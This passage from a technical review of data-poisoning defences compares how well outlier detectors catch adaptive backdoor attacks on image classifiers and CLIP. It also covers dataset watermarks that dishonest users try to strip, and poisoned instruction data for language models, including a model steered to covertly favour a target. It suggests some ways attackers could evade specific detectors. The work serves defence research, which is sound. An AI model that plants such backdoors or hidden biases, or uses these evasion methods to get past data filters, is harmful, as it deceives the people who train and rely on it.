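After filtering and retraining, the ASR was between 62% and 78% for Adaptive-Blend and at least 93% for Adaptive-Patch. The detectors failed even though the test conditions favoured them. Qi and colleagues gave spectral signatures and SPECTRE the true number of mislabelled poisons. They also ran each detector on two networks, one trained with the usual random changes to the images and one without, and used the better result.

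SPECTRE's results are the clearest evidence that the adaptive design caused the failure, because SPECTRE found nearly all the poisons in the ordinary versions. Activation clustering's zeros are much weaker evidence, since it also missed both ordinary attacks, probably because they used so few poisons. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of poisons in the ordinary overlay attack to 300, activation clustering found 85.3% of them.

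#### What the attacker gives up

Evading the detector this way also weakens the backdoor. With no correctly labelled triggered images, Adaptive-Blend had an ASR of 89.0% without a defence, but SPECTRE found 67.3% of the poisons, and the ASR after retraining was 9.1%. Adding 150 such images lowered the undefended ASR to 76.5% but raised the ASR after SPECTRE to 69.0%. Adding more weakened the backdoor further.

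The attack also needs a fairly low poisoning rate. With about 1,000 mislabelled poisons it became much easier to detect, because the trigger appeared often enough for the network to learn a strong signal for it anyway. But a low rate isn't enough by itself, since SPECTRE still found 84% of the poisons in an ordinary overlay attack with only 50 poisons.

Results were mixed on other datasets and with another network. On ten classes from ImageNet, SPECTRE found every poison in the ordinary attacks but none in the adaptive ones. On traffic signs, it also found none in the adaptive attacks, but it had missed three of the four ordinary attacks too. Spectral signatures caught 43.0% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons and 74.4% of the Adaptive-Patch poisons on the traffic signs, but also flagged about 18% and 25% of the clean images, respectively. On CIFAR-10 with a different network, VGG-16, spectral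 signatures caught more than half of the poisons in each adaptive attack.

The attack left a difference between the features of poisoned and clean samples, though a much smaller one than the ordinary attacks left. Qi and colleagues found it by using their knowledge of which samples were poisoned to fit the best boundary between the two groups. The four detectors couldn't find it without that information. This illustrates the argument by Khaddaj and colleagues that every detector depends on an assumption an attack might violate. It doesn't rule out detectors with better assumptions or with some trusted data.

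The attack was designed to evade one family of defences and did less well against some others. STRIP, which overlays an input with clean images and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable, caught 99.9% of Adaptive-Patch's triggered test inputs while rejecting 10% of clean ones. An attacker could avoid STRIP by using a weaker trigger at test time, but in one test this reduced the attack success rate to 25.6%. STRIP found only 21.3% of the poisoned samples when it was used to clean the training set.

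### Attackers who control more than the data

Papers on backdoors differ in how much control they give the attacker. *IBD-PSC* (2024) divides attacks into those that only poison the data, those that also control the training, and those that control the finished model. Koh et al. and Qi et al. study attackers who only supply data.

An attacker who runs the training can also add a term to the training objective that rewards the network for giving poisoned and clean samples the same features. Qi and colleagues cite several such attacks and say these make the two groups completely indistinguishable in feature space, which their own attack did not achieve. They leave open whether poisoning the data alone could do this.

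Attacks in which the attacker trains the model and hands it to the victim are poor evidence of how well training-set filters work, because the poisoned samples never have to pass the victim's filter. These attacks matter more for detectors that check inputs to a finished model, such as the novelty detectors that the New York University group fitted to clean samples.

#### Backdoors in the outlier detector

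An attacker can also target outlier detection itself, not just get poison past a detector so that a classifier learns a backdoor. Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024), in *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, planted a backdoor that changes which inputs a deployed model treats as outliers. Inputs that the model classifies with low confidence count as outliers. One type of trigger makes an outlier look normal, and another makes a normal input look like an outlier without changing its predicted class.

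The attacker could alter up to 10% of the training data but had no control over the training. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the poisoned model separated normal from unusual inputs with an AUC of 84.1% without triggers and 2.3% with them, so with triggers it almost always ranked the inputs the wrong way round. Nine existing backdoor attacks only reduced the AUC to between 44% and 60%, because they make the model confuse known classes with one another rather than with unfamiliar inputs. After each of seven backdoor defences, the AUC under the new attack was still below 16%.

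This is a danger for a self-driving car that relies on such a score to recognise strange objects. A training-set filter that scored samples by the confidence of a network trained on the suspect data might be similarly vulnerable, but Taghavi and Mirzaei studied triggers on inputs at test time, so their work doesn't show that the same poison would pass such a filter.

### Newer detectors against Adaptive-Blend

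Adaptive-Blend has become a standard test for later detectors. Yang and colleagues included it when they evaluated SCR, which subtracts a mixture of clean references from each sample and looks for a shift that many of the remainders share. The table gives each detector's TPR and FPR, in per cent, against Adaptive-Blend.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 98.6 / 3.57 | 99.8 / 0.62 | 98.7 / 0.30 |
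| AGPD | 97.0 / 0.17 | 94.2 / 1.08 | 97.7 / 33.43 |
| PSBD | 90.4 / 21.51 | 9.6 / 1.21 | 3.0 / 3.60 |
| SPECTRE | 83.4 / 0.17 | 17.2 / 0.84 | 56.0 / 0.13 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 64.0 / 5.01 | 78.6 / 5.05 | 29.3 / 5.02 |
| Beatrix | 40.8 / 3.72 | 13.6 / 3.81 | 7.0 / 5.32 |
| FLARE | 1.0 / 9.90 | 0.2 / 0.98 | 0.0 / 0.49 |
| Confusion Training | 0.0 / 5.57 | 98.6 / 0.41 | 85.0 / 3.92 |

SCAn failed to identify the poisoned class on any of the three datasets.

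SCR was the only detector that did well on all three, but AGPD was arguably better on CIFAR-10 alone. AGPD, which examines the gradients of the network's activations, found almost as many poisons as SCR with about a twentieth of the false alarms. SCR's FPR of 3.57% means it flagged roughly 1,750 clean images along with the 493 poisons it found. If all of those clean images came from the target class, the class would lose more than a third of its clean images. However, AGPD found none of the poisons in three of the four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10.

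Confusion Training trains a network on deliberately mislabelled clean samples, which makes the normal task hard to learn but leaves the backdoor easy to learn. Several of the researchers who developed it also designed the Adaptive-Blend attack. Confusion Training found none of that attack's poisons on CIFAR-10 but 98.6% of them on CIFAR-100, which shows how little we can learn about a detector from a single test.

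#### An easier version of the attack

SPECTRE found 83.4% of the poisons on CIFAR-10 in Yang and colleagues' study, but only 6.9% in the original study by Qi and colleagues. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues mislabelled 500 images, or 1% of the dataset, while Qi and colleagues mislabelled 150 and warned that larger numbers were easier to detect. Yang and colleagues also told SPECTRE which class was the target and how many poisons there were, and they used a different network.

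The larger number of poisons probably helped SCR too. Poisons made up about 9% of the target class on CIFAR-10, compared with about 3% in the original attack, and a larger share on the other two datasets. A test with 150 poisons on CIFAR-10 would be harder and would show whether SCR can handle the attack at the strength its designers intended.

Even a good result in that test would be against an attack designed to evade older detectors. Qi and colleagues built Adaptive-Blend four years before SCR, to defeat methods that look for clusters in the features themselves. Yang and colleagues separately evaluated an adaptive attack designed for SCR. That evaluation is a more relevant test of an informed attacker than any figure in the table, and the 98.6% is not a substitute for it.

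An attacker who knew SCR would have two obvious assumptions to attack. SCR needs the poisoned samples to share a direction of shift after it subtracts the clean references, and it flags a class only if that class's shift is much stronger than is typical of the other classes. An attack with many target classes could weaken that contrast, because the typical class would then be poisoned too.

### Following a sample through the network

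Some detectors track how a sample's neighbours change from layer to layer. At each layer, TED (topological evolution dynamics) measures how close an input is to samples of the class the network finally predicts, compared with samples of other classes. A clean picture of a ship should be close to other ships in most layers, while a picture of a frog with a trigger that makes the network predict "ship" should be close to frogs in the early layers and to ships only in later ones.

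Mo, Cheng and colleagues, who had developed the original TED, report in *TED-LaST* (2025) that Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch defeated it as well. Both attacks were older than TED and had not been designed against it. *TED++* (2025) offers an explanation. Clean samples stay close to a thin, curved surface in feature space, while poisoned ones drift away from it and later return to the area near the clean samples. A ranking of neighbours doesn't record where the surface is, so a sample that has left it can still appear to have normal neighbours.

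Mo and colleagues' new version, TED-LaST, uses the samples' labels to follow the path from the original class to the target class, which tends to be longer for triggered inputs. It also gives more weight to the layers where clean and triggered inputs differ most.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and 100 classes of ImageNet, and report precision above 90% and F1 scores above 85% against every adaptive attack they tried. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, so these figures imply that the detector caught at least about 74% of triggered inputs.

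Precision would also be lower on a training set with few poisoned samples. A detector with 90% precision and an 80% TPR on an even mix of clean and triggered inputs would have only about 8% precision at a poisoning rate of 1%.

Mo and colleagues also tested a new attack, which they call an enhanced adaptive attack. It combines the methods behind Adaptive-Blend with a trigger whose target class depends on the image it appears on, so no single class holds all the poisoned samples. This makes it harder than Adaptive-Blend for detectors that assume one target class. Yang and colleagues' comparison does not include this attack.

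However, the enhanced attack combines known methods for hiding poison from detectors in general. Mo and colleagues designed TED-LaST with those same methods in mind and named it after them, so the attack fairly tests whether the defence solves the problems they had identified. It does not test whether TED-LaST would catch an attacker who started from its own measurements and shaped the poison to follow a normal path through the most heavily weighted layers.

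### A stealthier attack on CLIP

DAO, the density score that adjusts for local dimension, ranked poisons almost perfectly in most of the original CLIP experiments. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested DAO against a new attack on CLIP. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model on 500,000 image-caption pairs, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned. With no defence, the ASR was 99.99%.

Part of that success relied on control over training, because the full attack adds terms to the training objective that help the backdoor survive later fine-tuning. Without those terms the ASR was 98.92%, so an attacker who could only supply data would have been almost as successful before any defence was applied.

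BadCLIP++ makes it less safe to assume that poisoned samples lie far from clean data. Earlier attacks on CLIP often replaced a caption with a fixed phrase about the target. BadCLIP++ keeps the original caption and mixes the target into it. It also uses images and a trigger chosen to bring the poisoned samples' features closer to those of real examples of the target. The comparison below includes BadCLIP++ and some of the ten other attacks in the same test.

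| Attack | Poisons found by DAO |
|---|---|
| Faint overlay | 94.32% |
| Warp | 93.25% |
| Patch | 78.32% |
| BadCLIP, the previous version | 72.82% |
| BadCLIP++ | 68.38% |

DAO found 68% of the BadCLIP++ poisons, a smaller share than for any other attack but only about four percentage points lower than for the previous version. The comparison gives no FPR for DAO, so this figure is hard to judge. It would be a respectable result if DAO had flagged 1% of the clean pairs and a poor one if it had flagged half of them. The figure also can't be compared directly with the AUCs in the original CLIP experiments, both because the FPR is missing and because those experiments trained models from scratch instead of fine-tuning one.

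At that detection rate, about 474 poisons would remain, just under 0.1% of the data. In the original CLIP experiments, most triggers worked at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The number of poisons needed depends on the attack, and the test of DAO did not measure the ASR after retraining, so it doesn't show whether 474 would be enough for BadCLIP++.

Liang and colleagues also trained the trigger to cluster the poisons' features tightly, so masking could have contributed. If they scored samples in random batches of 1,024, as the original software allows, the average batch would have held only about three poisons, too few to mask one another at k = 16. Closeness to clean data would then be the more likely explanation. If they searched all 500,000 pairs at once, masking would have hidden the cluster well.

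BadCLIP++ is designed to be inconspicuous in general, not to evade DAO in particular. Liang and colleagues tested it against 19 defences of several kinds. An attacker who optimised the poison directly against a local density score, as Koh and colleagues did with the plain k-distance, might do considerably better.

PSBD, another filter in the same test, looks for samples whose predictions shift unusually when parts of the network are randomly switched off. It flagged 50.4% of the clean pairs but only 0.3% of the BadCLIP++ poisons, so it separated the two clearly but put the poisons on the wrong side. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the poisons are indistinguishable from clean data, but if they were, PSBD would have flagged about half of them too. A defender who somehow knew about the reversal could find nearly all of the poisons by reversing the score, though doing the same against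 an ordinary patch would miss 94% of the poisons.

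## Finding watermarked samples in a dataset

A detector that finds poisoned samples can also help someone hide the misuse of data. Many owners release datasets for research only, but they can't see what a company uses to train its models. Some therefore watermark their data before publishing it. They alter some of the samples so that any model trained on them picks up a recognisable quirk, then test suspect models for that quirk.

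This reverses the roles in the earlier sections. The rightful owner alters the samples, and a dishonest user runs the detector to find them and delete them before training.

### Three kinds of watermark

**Backdoor watermarks** use the same technique as a backdoor attack. In *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) added a trigger to 10% of the training samples and gave them all the same target label. To check a suspicious model, the owner submits 100 test inputs from outside the target class, each with and without the trigger. The owner then uses a paired t-test to check whether the trigger raises the probability of the target class by more than a set margin, here 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the p-values were 10⁻⁵⁶ or smaller for models trained on the watermarked data, and 1 for models trained without it.

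**Radioactive data**, which Sablayrolles and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the true labels and has no trigger. Tekgul and Asokan (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings*, describe the method. The owner picks a random direction u in feature space and alters each selected image x slightly, so that its features move along u. The altered image x̃ minimises

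−(φ(x̃) − φ(x)) · u + λ₁‖x̃ − x‖ + λ₂‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖,

where φ computes features with the owner's own network. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ penalise large changes to the pixels and the features. A classifier trained on these images tends to align its weights with u. An owner who can inspect the weights measures this alignment and compares it with what chance would produce. An owner who can only query the model checks whether its loss is lower on the altered images than on the originals.

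**Data taggants** rely on secret keys, each an image of random noise paired with a randomly chosen label. In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) perturb ordinary images that already have a key's label, so that training on them has much the same effect as training on the key, which is never in the dataset itself. They compute the perturbations by gradient matching, the technique behind one of the triggerless attacks described earlier.

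To prove that a model was trained on the dataset, the owner submits the keys to the model and counts how many times a key's label is among the top 10 predictions for that key. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the labels are random, so a model that wasn't trained on the dataset has a 1% chance of matching each key. The probability that it matches at least 8 out of 10 is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### How much of the watermark a user has to remove

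An attacker usually wants a backdoor to work nearly every time, but an owner only needs an effect too large to be a coincidence. Li and colleagues prove that the test for a backdoor watermark succeeds if

√(m − 1) · (W − β − τ) > t · √(W − W²).

Here m is the number of test inputs, W is the watermark's success rate, measured the same way as an ASR, τ is the margin, and t is the critical value of the t-distribution. The model must give the target class a probability below β on clean inputs. With m = 100, β = 0.05, τ = 0.2 and a significance level of 5%, a success rate of about 33% is enough.

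A filter that partly succeeds against an attacker can therefore be useless to a dishonest user. For example, SAGE reduced the ASR of two clean-label backdoors from about 94% to 46% and 34%. If those backdoors had been watermarks, the owner could still have proved that the model was trained on the data.

Data taggants may be easier to disable this way. When Bouaziz and colleagues altered 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,280 images, an average of 87.5% of the keys matched. When they altered 0.01%, only 5% matched, too few to serve as proof. A user who found and removed nine out of ten taggants might therefore defeat the test, assuming the rest had no more effect than a watermark that small to begin with.

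### The case for testing watermarks with outlier detectors

Tekgul and Asokan point out that a dishonest user has the complete dataset and full control over training, so the user can discard any watermarked samples found by a quick look or an outlier detector. They therefore require that watermarked samples look like the originals and be hard to find with simple clustering and out-of-distribution detectors.

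They conclude that backdoor watermarks fail this requirement and radioactive data passes, but they didn't run a detector on either. They argue that simple clustering should expose backdoor watermarks because the samples have false labels and lie far from their true classes. Whether clustering works depends on the features, since a network trained on the altered data may place mislabelled samples near others with the same label. The argument also doesn't apply to clean-label backdoor watermarks.

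For radioactive data, they compared original and altered CIFAR-10 images by eye. They could recognise some altered images, but the changes resembled random noise, and they thought finding all of them might be difficult.

A detector might find watermarked images better than a person can, because radioactive data is designed to move many images in the same direction in feature space. Spectral signatures and SCR test for this kind of shared shift. Tekgul and Asokan altered 10% or 20% of each class, so a shift of length d would add 0.09d² or 0.16d² to the variance along u. Whether this increase is detectable depends on how much the clean images vary and how small λ₂ keeps the shift.

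The user might also wait for the owner's queries. To test a model that only answers queries, the owner has to submit some of the altered images, which the user already has. Tekgul and Asokan suggest that the user could check each query against the training set and answer randomly if it matches, but they left testing this to future work.

### Backdoor watermarks in images, text and graphs

Li and colleagues ran ABL, a detector that looks for samples whose training loss falls unusually quickly, on their watermarked datasets. It found the watermarked samples in CIFAR-10 and in a 200-class subset of ImageNet, but failed on two text datasets (film reviews and encyclopaedia entries) and two graph datasets (scientific collaborations and Reddit discussions).

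They don't explain the difference. The failure on the Reddit graphs is surprising because the trained models classified only about half of the clean test graphs correctly but almost always responded to the trigger. The clean and watermarked graphs should therefore have had quite different losses by the end of training. But ABL selects samples early in training, when the losses may not yet have differed much.

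The image results are also weak evidence about subtle watermarks, since a user could have found these watermarks without a detector. The ImageNet subset had 500 images per class, and the researchers watermarked 10% of all the images, or 10,000, and gave them the same label. If they drew these images evenly from all classes, the target class would have had about 10,450 images and every other class about 450. A user could then have identified the target class by counting labels, and about 96% of its images would have been watermarked.

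An owner could avoid much of this imbalance by altering fewer samples. Li and colleagues found that almost all of their watermarks still worked well when 1% of samples were altered. At that rate, the target class in the ImageNet subset would still be about three times the normal size. In a dataset with only two classes, such as the film reviews, the imbalance would be hard to notice.

### Data taggants in ImageNet

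Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether several detectors could find taggants that made up 0.1% of ImageNet. They assumed a user who knows which classes contain taggants and has a network trained on the unaltered data. Using that network's features, they ranked images with a nearest-neighbour outlier score. With the best choice of k, they report a detection rate below 1.1% among the 1,000 highest-scoring images.

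That rate could be the share of the 1,000 images that were taggants or the share of all taggants that were among those 1,000 images. Either way, the detector found at most about 14 taggants. That could be better or worse than chance, depending on how many images were ranked.

| Images ranked | Share that are taggants | Taggants expected in a random 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.28 million | 0.1% | About 1 |
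| Only the ten or so classes with taggants | About 10% | About 100 |

Finding 14 taggants would be well above chance if the ranking covered the whole dataset, though still useless for removing the watermark, but far below chance if it covered only the affected classes.

Bouaziz and colleagues don't give the number of images. They describe the results as outlier detection on the signed dataset, which suggests the larger pool. But they also assume that the user knows the affected classes, and knowing them would help only with the smaller pool. The smaller pool seems more likely.

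They also tried DBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and treats isolated points as outliers. It did significantly worse than chance.

The results for three detectors from the poisoning literature include the share of all data that each one flagged, so the comparison with chance doesn't depend on the size of the pool.

| Detector | Taggants flagged | All data flagged | Ratio (1 = chance) |
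|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral clustering | 12.7% | 10.8% | 1.18 |
| Activation clustering | 48.7% | 51.2% | 0.95 |
| Deep k-NN | 6.9% | 7.7% | 0.90 |

None of these methods would be useful to a dishonest user. Spectral clustering flagged taggants slightly more often than other images, but a user who deleted everything it flagged would lose over a tenth of the data and leave 87% of the taggants. Activation clustering flagged more than half of the data, which the usual version can't do because it flags only the smaller of two clusters in each class, so the researchers must have used a different rule.

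Deep k-NN's result shows why the share of clean data flagged matters. In Han and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with the same limit on pixel changes, it flagged a similar share of gradient-matching poisons (7.8%) but less than 0.4% of clean images, so a poison was about 20 times as likely to be flagged. On ImageNet, the method didn't distinguish taggants from clean images. One possible reason is that the network's validation accuracy was only about 64%, so many clean images probably had neighbours from other classes.

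#### Whether a clean network helps the user

Bouaziz and colleagues treat access to a clean network as an advantage for the user, since most out-of-distribution detectors need clean data to learn what is normal. But as with poisoned samples, a network trained on the altered data might separate the taggants better, because it has learned the watermark. A real user would have such a network, because only the altered dataset is available to train on. The two outlier scores used only the clean network's features, so their failure doesn't rule out better results with a network trained on the altered data.

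#### Clusters of taggants

Bouaziz and colleagues inspected DBSCAN's clusters by hand and found that some contained many taggants. They think the taggants' features lie too close together to look like anomalies, an effect called masking. If the taggants are divided evenly among ten keys, each key has about 128, all in a single class of about 1,300 images, which is enough for taggants to be one another's nearest neighbours.

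They suggest that a user with enough resources could inspect clusters instead of individual images, but they didn't test this. If each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes split into ten clusters, a user who looked at five images per cluster would view 50,000 images instead of 1.28 million. A user who knew which classes were affected would need to view only about 500.

The user would still have to recognise the perturbations. Most of the example taggants look unaltered, but some have a faint pattern that could be mistaken for film grain. A user might overlook that pattern in one image but notice it in several from the same cluster. An automatic search for clusters may not be enough, since activation clustering, which also divides each class into groups, did no better than chance.

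A user might avoid detection without finding the taggants. When the owner prepared them with one type of network and the user trained another type with different data augmentation, often only about one key in ten matched. Even a model that wasn't trained on the dataset has almost a 10% chance of matching at least one key.

### Tests of newer watermarks

Later watermarks mostly keep true labels and limit how much each pixel can change, which should make them harder to filter out. But tests of their robustness often don't include a search for the altered training samples.

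*Domain Watermark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to recognise images with a particular distortion that ordinary models usually misclassify. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary model classified 13% of the distorted images correctly, compared with about 90% for a model trained on the watermarked data. Because the watermark makes the model more accurate on these images, it doesn't create a backdoor that others could exploit.

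Guo and colleagues worried that users would notice and remove the distorted images if the dataset contained them, so they planted faintly perturbed images that have a similar effect on training. The owner uses the distorted images only to query a suspicious model.

Guo and colleagues tested two detectors on these queries. ShrinkPad, which transforms an input to see whether the prediction changes, detected 87 of 900. SCALE-UP, which checks whether predictions stay the same as the pixel values increase, had an AUC of about 58%. They suggest SCALE-UP failed because the watermarked model classifies the distorted images correctly, so the images behave like normal inputs. Neither test shows whether a user could find the faintly perturbed images in the training set.

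In *X-Mark*, Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026) designed a clean-label backdoor watermark for chest X-rays. They concentrated the changes in the parts of the image that matter most to a classifier and penalised fine detail that would disappear when a user shrinks the scan. The watermark had a success rate of 100%, even when they altered only 1% of the images. They tested it against fine-tuning and pruning, both of which change the trained model. They argue that automated methods would struggle to detect the watermark because the model's attention stays on the chest instead of on an obvious trigger, but they didn't run an outlier detector on the training set.

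Their results suggest that a watermark that blends in could lead to false accusations. When they queried an honest model, the watermark raised the probability of the target label by an average of 0.26, about the same as the test's margin of 0.25. The result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.41), but an earlier watermark of the same type nearly led to a false accusation, with a rise of 0.29 and p = 0.058. Kulkarni and colleagues think the perturbations may resemble features that classifiers already learn from X-rays. They suggest that out-of-distribution perturbations might solve the problem, but those could also be easier for a detector to find.

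Broader reviews have also criticised how researchers test watermarks. *SoK Dataset Copyright Auditing in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) finds that robustness tests usually cover only part of the machine-learning process. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied eleven verification methods in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* and argue that weak tests have created a false sense of security. In *DATABench*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with 17 ways of evading an audit, including detecting the planted features.

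Some owners may avoid the problem by not adding watermarked samples. *DataGuard*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, compares how a model responds to the owner's dataset with how it responds to data that wasn't used for training. The dataset contains no altered samples, so an outlier detector can't help the user.

### Could malicious poison hide equally well?

A backdoor watermark with false labels is technically the same as a backdoor attack, so evidence about detecting one applies directly to the other. It is less clear whether that evidence applies to data taggants. They use a technique from poisoning research, but a dataset owner needs a much weaker effect than an attacker does. A key's label only has to be among the top 10 predictions out of 1,000, while an attacker normally needs the chosen label to come first.

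Bouaziz and colleagues also tried real test images as keys, which is close to an ordinary triggerless attack. They altered 0.1% of ImageNet in both cases, and the changes were about equally faint. The table gives results for the training setup they used to test the detectors.

| Keys | Chosen label comes first | Chosen label in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10% | 87.5% |
| Real test images | 0% | 27.5% |

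In this setup, the method never made the chosen label the model's first prediction for a real image. With simpler data augmentation, it did so for 15% of the real images, but the researchers didn't run the detectors on a dataset altered that way. The fact that the taggants evaded detection therefore doesn't show that an effective attack could evade it equally well. An attacker could use all 1,280 altered images against one target instead of ten, or make larger changes to the images, but either might make the poison easier to find. Larger changes did so in Han and colleagues' tests of Deep k-NN.

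The owner also has advantages that many attackers lack. Bouaziz and colleagues trained a network on the whole dataset before choosing the perturbations, and they could alter any image. Someone who poisons a few web pages controls only a small part of the data and has to guess what the rest contains.

An attacker has more freedom than a dataset owner in choosing a perturbation. The owner can't use one that also affects models that weren't trained on the watermarked data, because the test would then accuse innocent people. An attacker would benefit from such a perturbation, since it would also work on models that weren't trained on the poisoned data.

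## Outlier detection in text for language models

Researchers built nearly all the detectors described so far for labelled images, but language models learn from text. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a sample is a whole document. In fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a task, a sample is usually an instruction with its answer.

Neither kind of sample normally has a class label, so deep k-NN has no neighbours' labels to compare, and spectral signatures and activation clustering can't examine one class at a time. The features may also be less useful for finding triggers. A common way to compare texts is to use a sentence-embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. Two questions about cooking will be neighbours even if one contains a trigger, so the trigger may be hard to detect. *A Survey on Backdoor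 Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists rare words, added sentences, unusual grammar and archaic style among the triggers.

Text gives the defender one advantage. An attacker who wants a language model to write a particular sentence usually has to put that sentence in the poisoned answers, where a detector may find it. To poison an image classifier, an attacker only needs to give some images the wrong label, and thousands of clean samples have that same label.

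### Comparing answers instead of inputs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, built a detector called RFTC on this observation. It works in three stages:

1. **Compare each answer with a reference.** A small, separate model answers the same input. RFTC splits the dataset's answer into sentences and calculates what share of each sentence's two-word sequences also appear in the reference answer. The lowest share is the sample's score. A sample below 10% is suspicious.
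2. **Group the suspicious answers.** RFTC turns each answer into a TF-IDF vector, which gives the most weight to words that are frequent in that answer but rare in the others. It then runs k-means with up to ten clusters, and stops adding clusters when another one would barely tighten the groups.
3. **Decide which groups are poisoned.** For each cluster, RFTC computes the average distance from its members to its centre. It treats the cluster with the largest average as clean and removes all the others.

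Suppose a poisoned translation reads "She had a clerical assistant to do her paperwork. Get out of my way!" and the reference model's version is "She had an office assistant to do her paperwork." The first sentence has eight two-word sequences, five of which appear in the reference. The second has four, none of which appear, so the sample's score is 0%. Scoring the whole answer at once would have hidden the insertion, because the matches in the good translation would have raised the score.

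The last stage reverses the assumption behind the k-distance: close grouping, which causes masking there, is what marks answers as poisoned here.

#### Detection rates

Chen, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama2-7B on two Chinese–English translation datasets (IWSLT2017 and WMT18) and a set of questions about short passages (CoQA). The triggers were rare words, pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh", and an unusual sentence structure. The poisoned answers ended with one of a few fixed sentences. Each table cell gives RFTC's true positive rate (TPR), then the attack success rate (ASR) without a defence, both in per cent.

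| Trigger | IWSLT2017 | WMT18 | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 97.6 / 91.8 | 99.7 / 91.3 | 96.1 / 98.0 |
| Pair of interjections | 97.1 / 91.0 | 99.7 / 88.7 | 95.9 / 98.7 |
| Sentence structure | 96.2 / 90.1 | 99.8 / 79.9 | 98.2 / 88.0 |

After filtering and retraining, the attack success rate was zero in all nine tests, and the false positive rate was 0.0%. GraCeFul, which clusters samples by the gradients they produce in the target model, was less reliable. On 10,000 pairs from IWSLT2017, it caught 49% of the samples poisoned with rare words, 34% of those poisoned with interjections and 98% of those with the unusual structure.

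RFTC also needed the least computation of the methods tested. It used 203 billion GPU operations per translation sample, compared with 1,254 billion for GraCeFul and 51,894 billion for a method that rewrites each input and compares the model's answers. The reference model for translation had only 78 million parameters, and one with 9 million did almost as well. Planting a different backdoor in the reference model did not affect the first stage, but a reference model with the same backdoor as the dataset might produce the malicious sentence itself, which would make the poisoned answer look normal.

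#### Why both stages are needed

Comparison with a reference alone found nearly every poisoned sample but also flagged 11% to 15% of the clean samples. Clustering alone needed more than the available 256 GB of memory on the full IWSLT2017 dataset. On the smaller sample, it wrongly flagged 23% to 44% of clean answers at the lowest poisoning rate.

The reference stage helps because it raises the share of poisoned samples before clustering. If 100 of 10,000 samples are poisoned and the stage keeps all of them along with 15% of the clean ones, the share rises from 1% to about 6%.

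RFTC still had one weak result, a TPR of 65.4% for rare words at the lowest rate on the smaller sample. That attack used three malicious sentences, so k-means probably found two of the groups and missed the third. Clustering alone also had TPRs close to one-third or two-thirds in some tests.

The groups of poisoned samples were large compared with those in other attacks on language models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues give poisoning rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, but their F1 scores imply that each rate applies to a single malicious sentence. In total, about 3% to 6% of the samples in the main tests were poisoned. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed would be a far smaller share of a large dataset, and k-means tends to miss small groups.

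#### Where the method could fail

The FPR of 0.0% applies only to datasets that contain poison. On clean data, RFTC removed 4.74% of IWSLT2017, 0.04% of WMT18 and 9.42% of CoQA, because whenever k-means returns at least two clusters, it keeps one and removes the rest, even if all of them are clean. Formulaic answers, such as the opening lines of meeting minutes, could form a tight group and look like poison.

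The reference comparison also depends on each input having roughly one right answer. Two good translations of a sentence share many word sequences, but two good short stories on the same theme may share almost none. The first stage would then flag nearly every story as suspicious, so the flagged set would no longer contain a higher proportion of poisoned samples than the full dataset. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks pose a difficulty.

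They didn't test an adaptive attacker either. An obvious way to evade RFTC would be to word the malicious message differently in every answer, so that the answers share little vocabulary and don't form a tight cluster.

### Direct tests of outlier scores on text

No published experiment seems to have used the k-distance, DAO or an ordinary one-class SVM to filter poisoned training text for a generative model, but the closest tests use related detectors.

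#### Instruction data

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, hid 100 poisoned samples among 5,040 mathematics problems with solutions. The poisoned samples, which did not plant a backdoor, paired requests for a question on some topic with ordinary mathematics questions. This taught the model to reveal problems other people had contributed.

The experiments used three anomaly detectors. CVDD learns a description of normal text, as a one-class SVM does for feature vectors. DATE learns to recognise alterations to text, and SIK converts text embeddings into sparse features. After duplicates were removed, each detector flagged the most unusual 2% of samples. A language model also judged the quality of each sample. Each table cell gives the true positive rate (TPR) and precision in per cent.

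| Detector | Instruction only | Answer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 / 0 | 38.8 / 36.9 | 14.3 / 13.6 |
| DATE | 40.0 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SIK | 0 / 0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Language-model judge | – | – | 4.1 / 1.7 |

CVDD's result on answers is well above chance, since only about 2% of the samples were poisoned. It may have detected the poisoned answers because they were questions rather than solutions. As with RFTC, detection worked better on answers than on instructions.

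DATE's 40% recall is less impressive than it looks. If it flagged about 100 instructions with 2% precision, it found two of only about five distinct poisoned instructions left after deduplication. The same few requests must have appeared many times in the original data, so counting repeated instructions might have worked better than any of these detectors.

#### Sentence embeddings

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested isolation forest, spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE on embeddings of instructions paired with their answers. To make the poison, they told one model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to unrelated instructions. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target.

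After filtering, GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite in 30% to 82% of its answers, depending on the target and the filter. When 10% of the data was removed at random instead, the range was 36% to 78%, so the detectors offered little or no protection.

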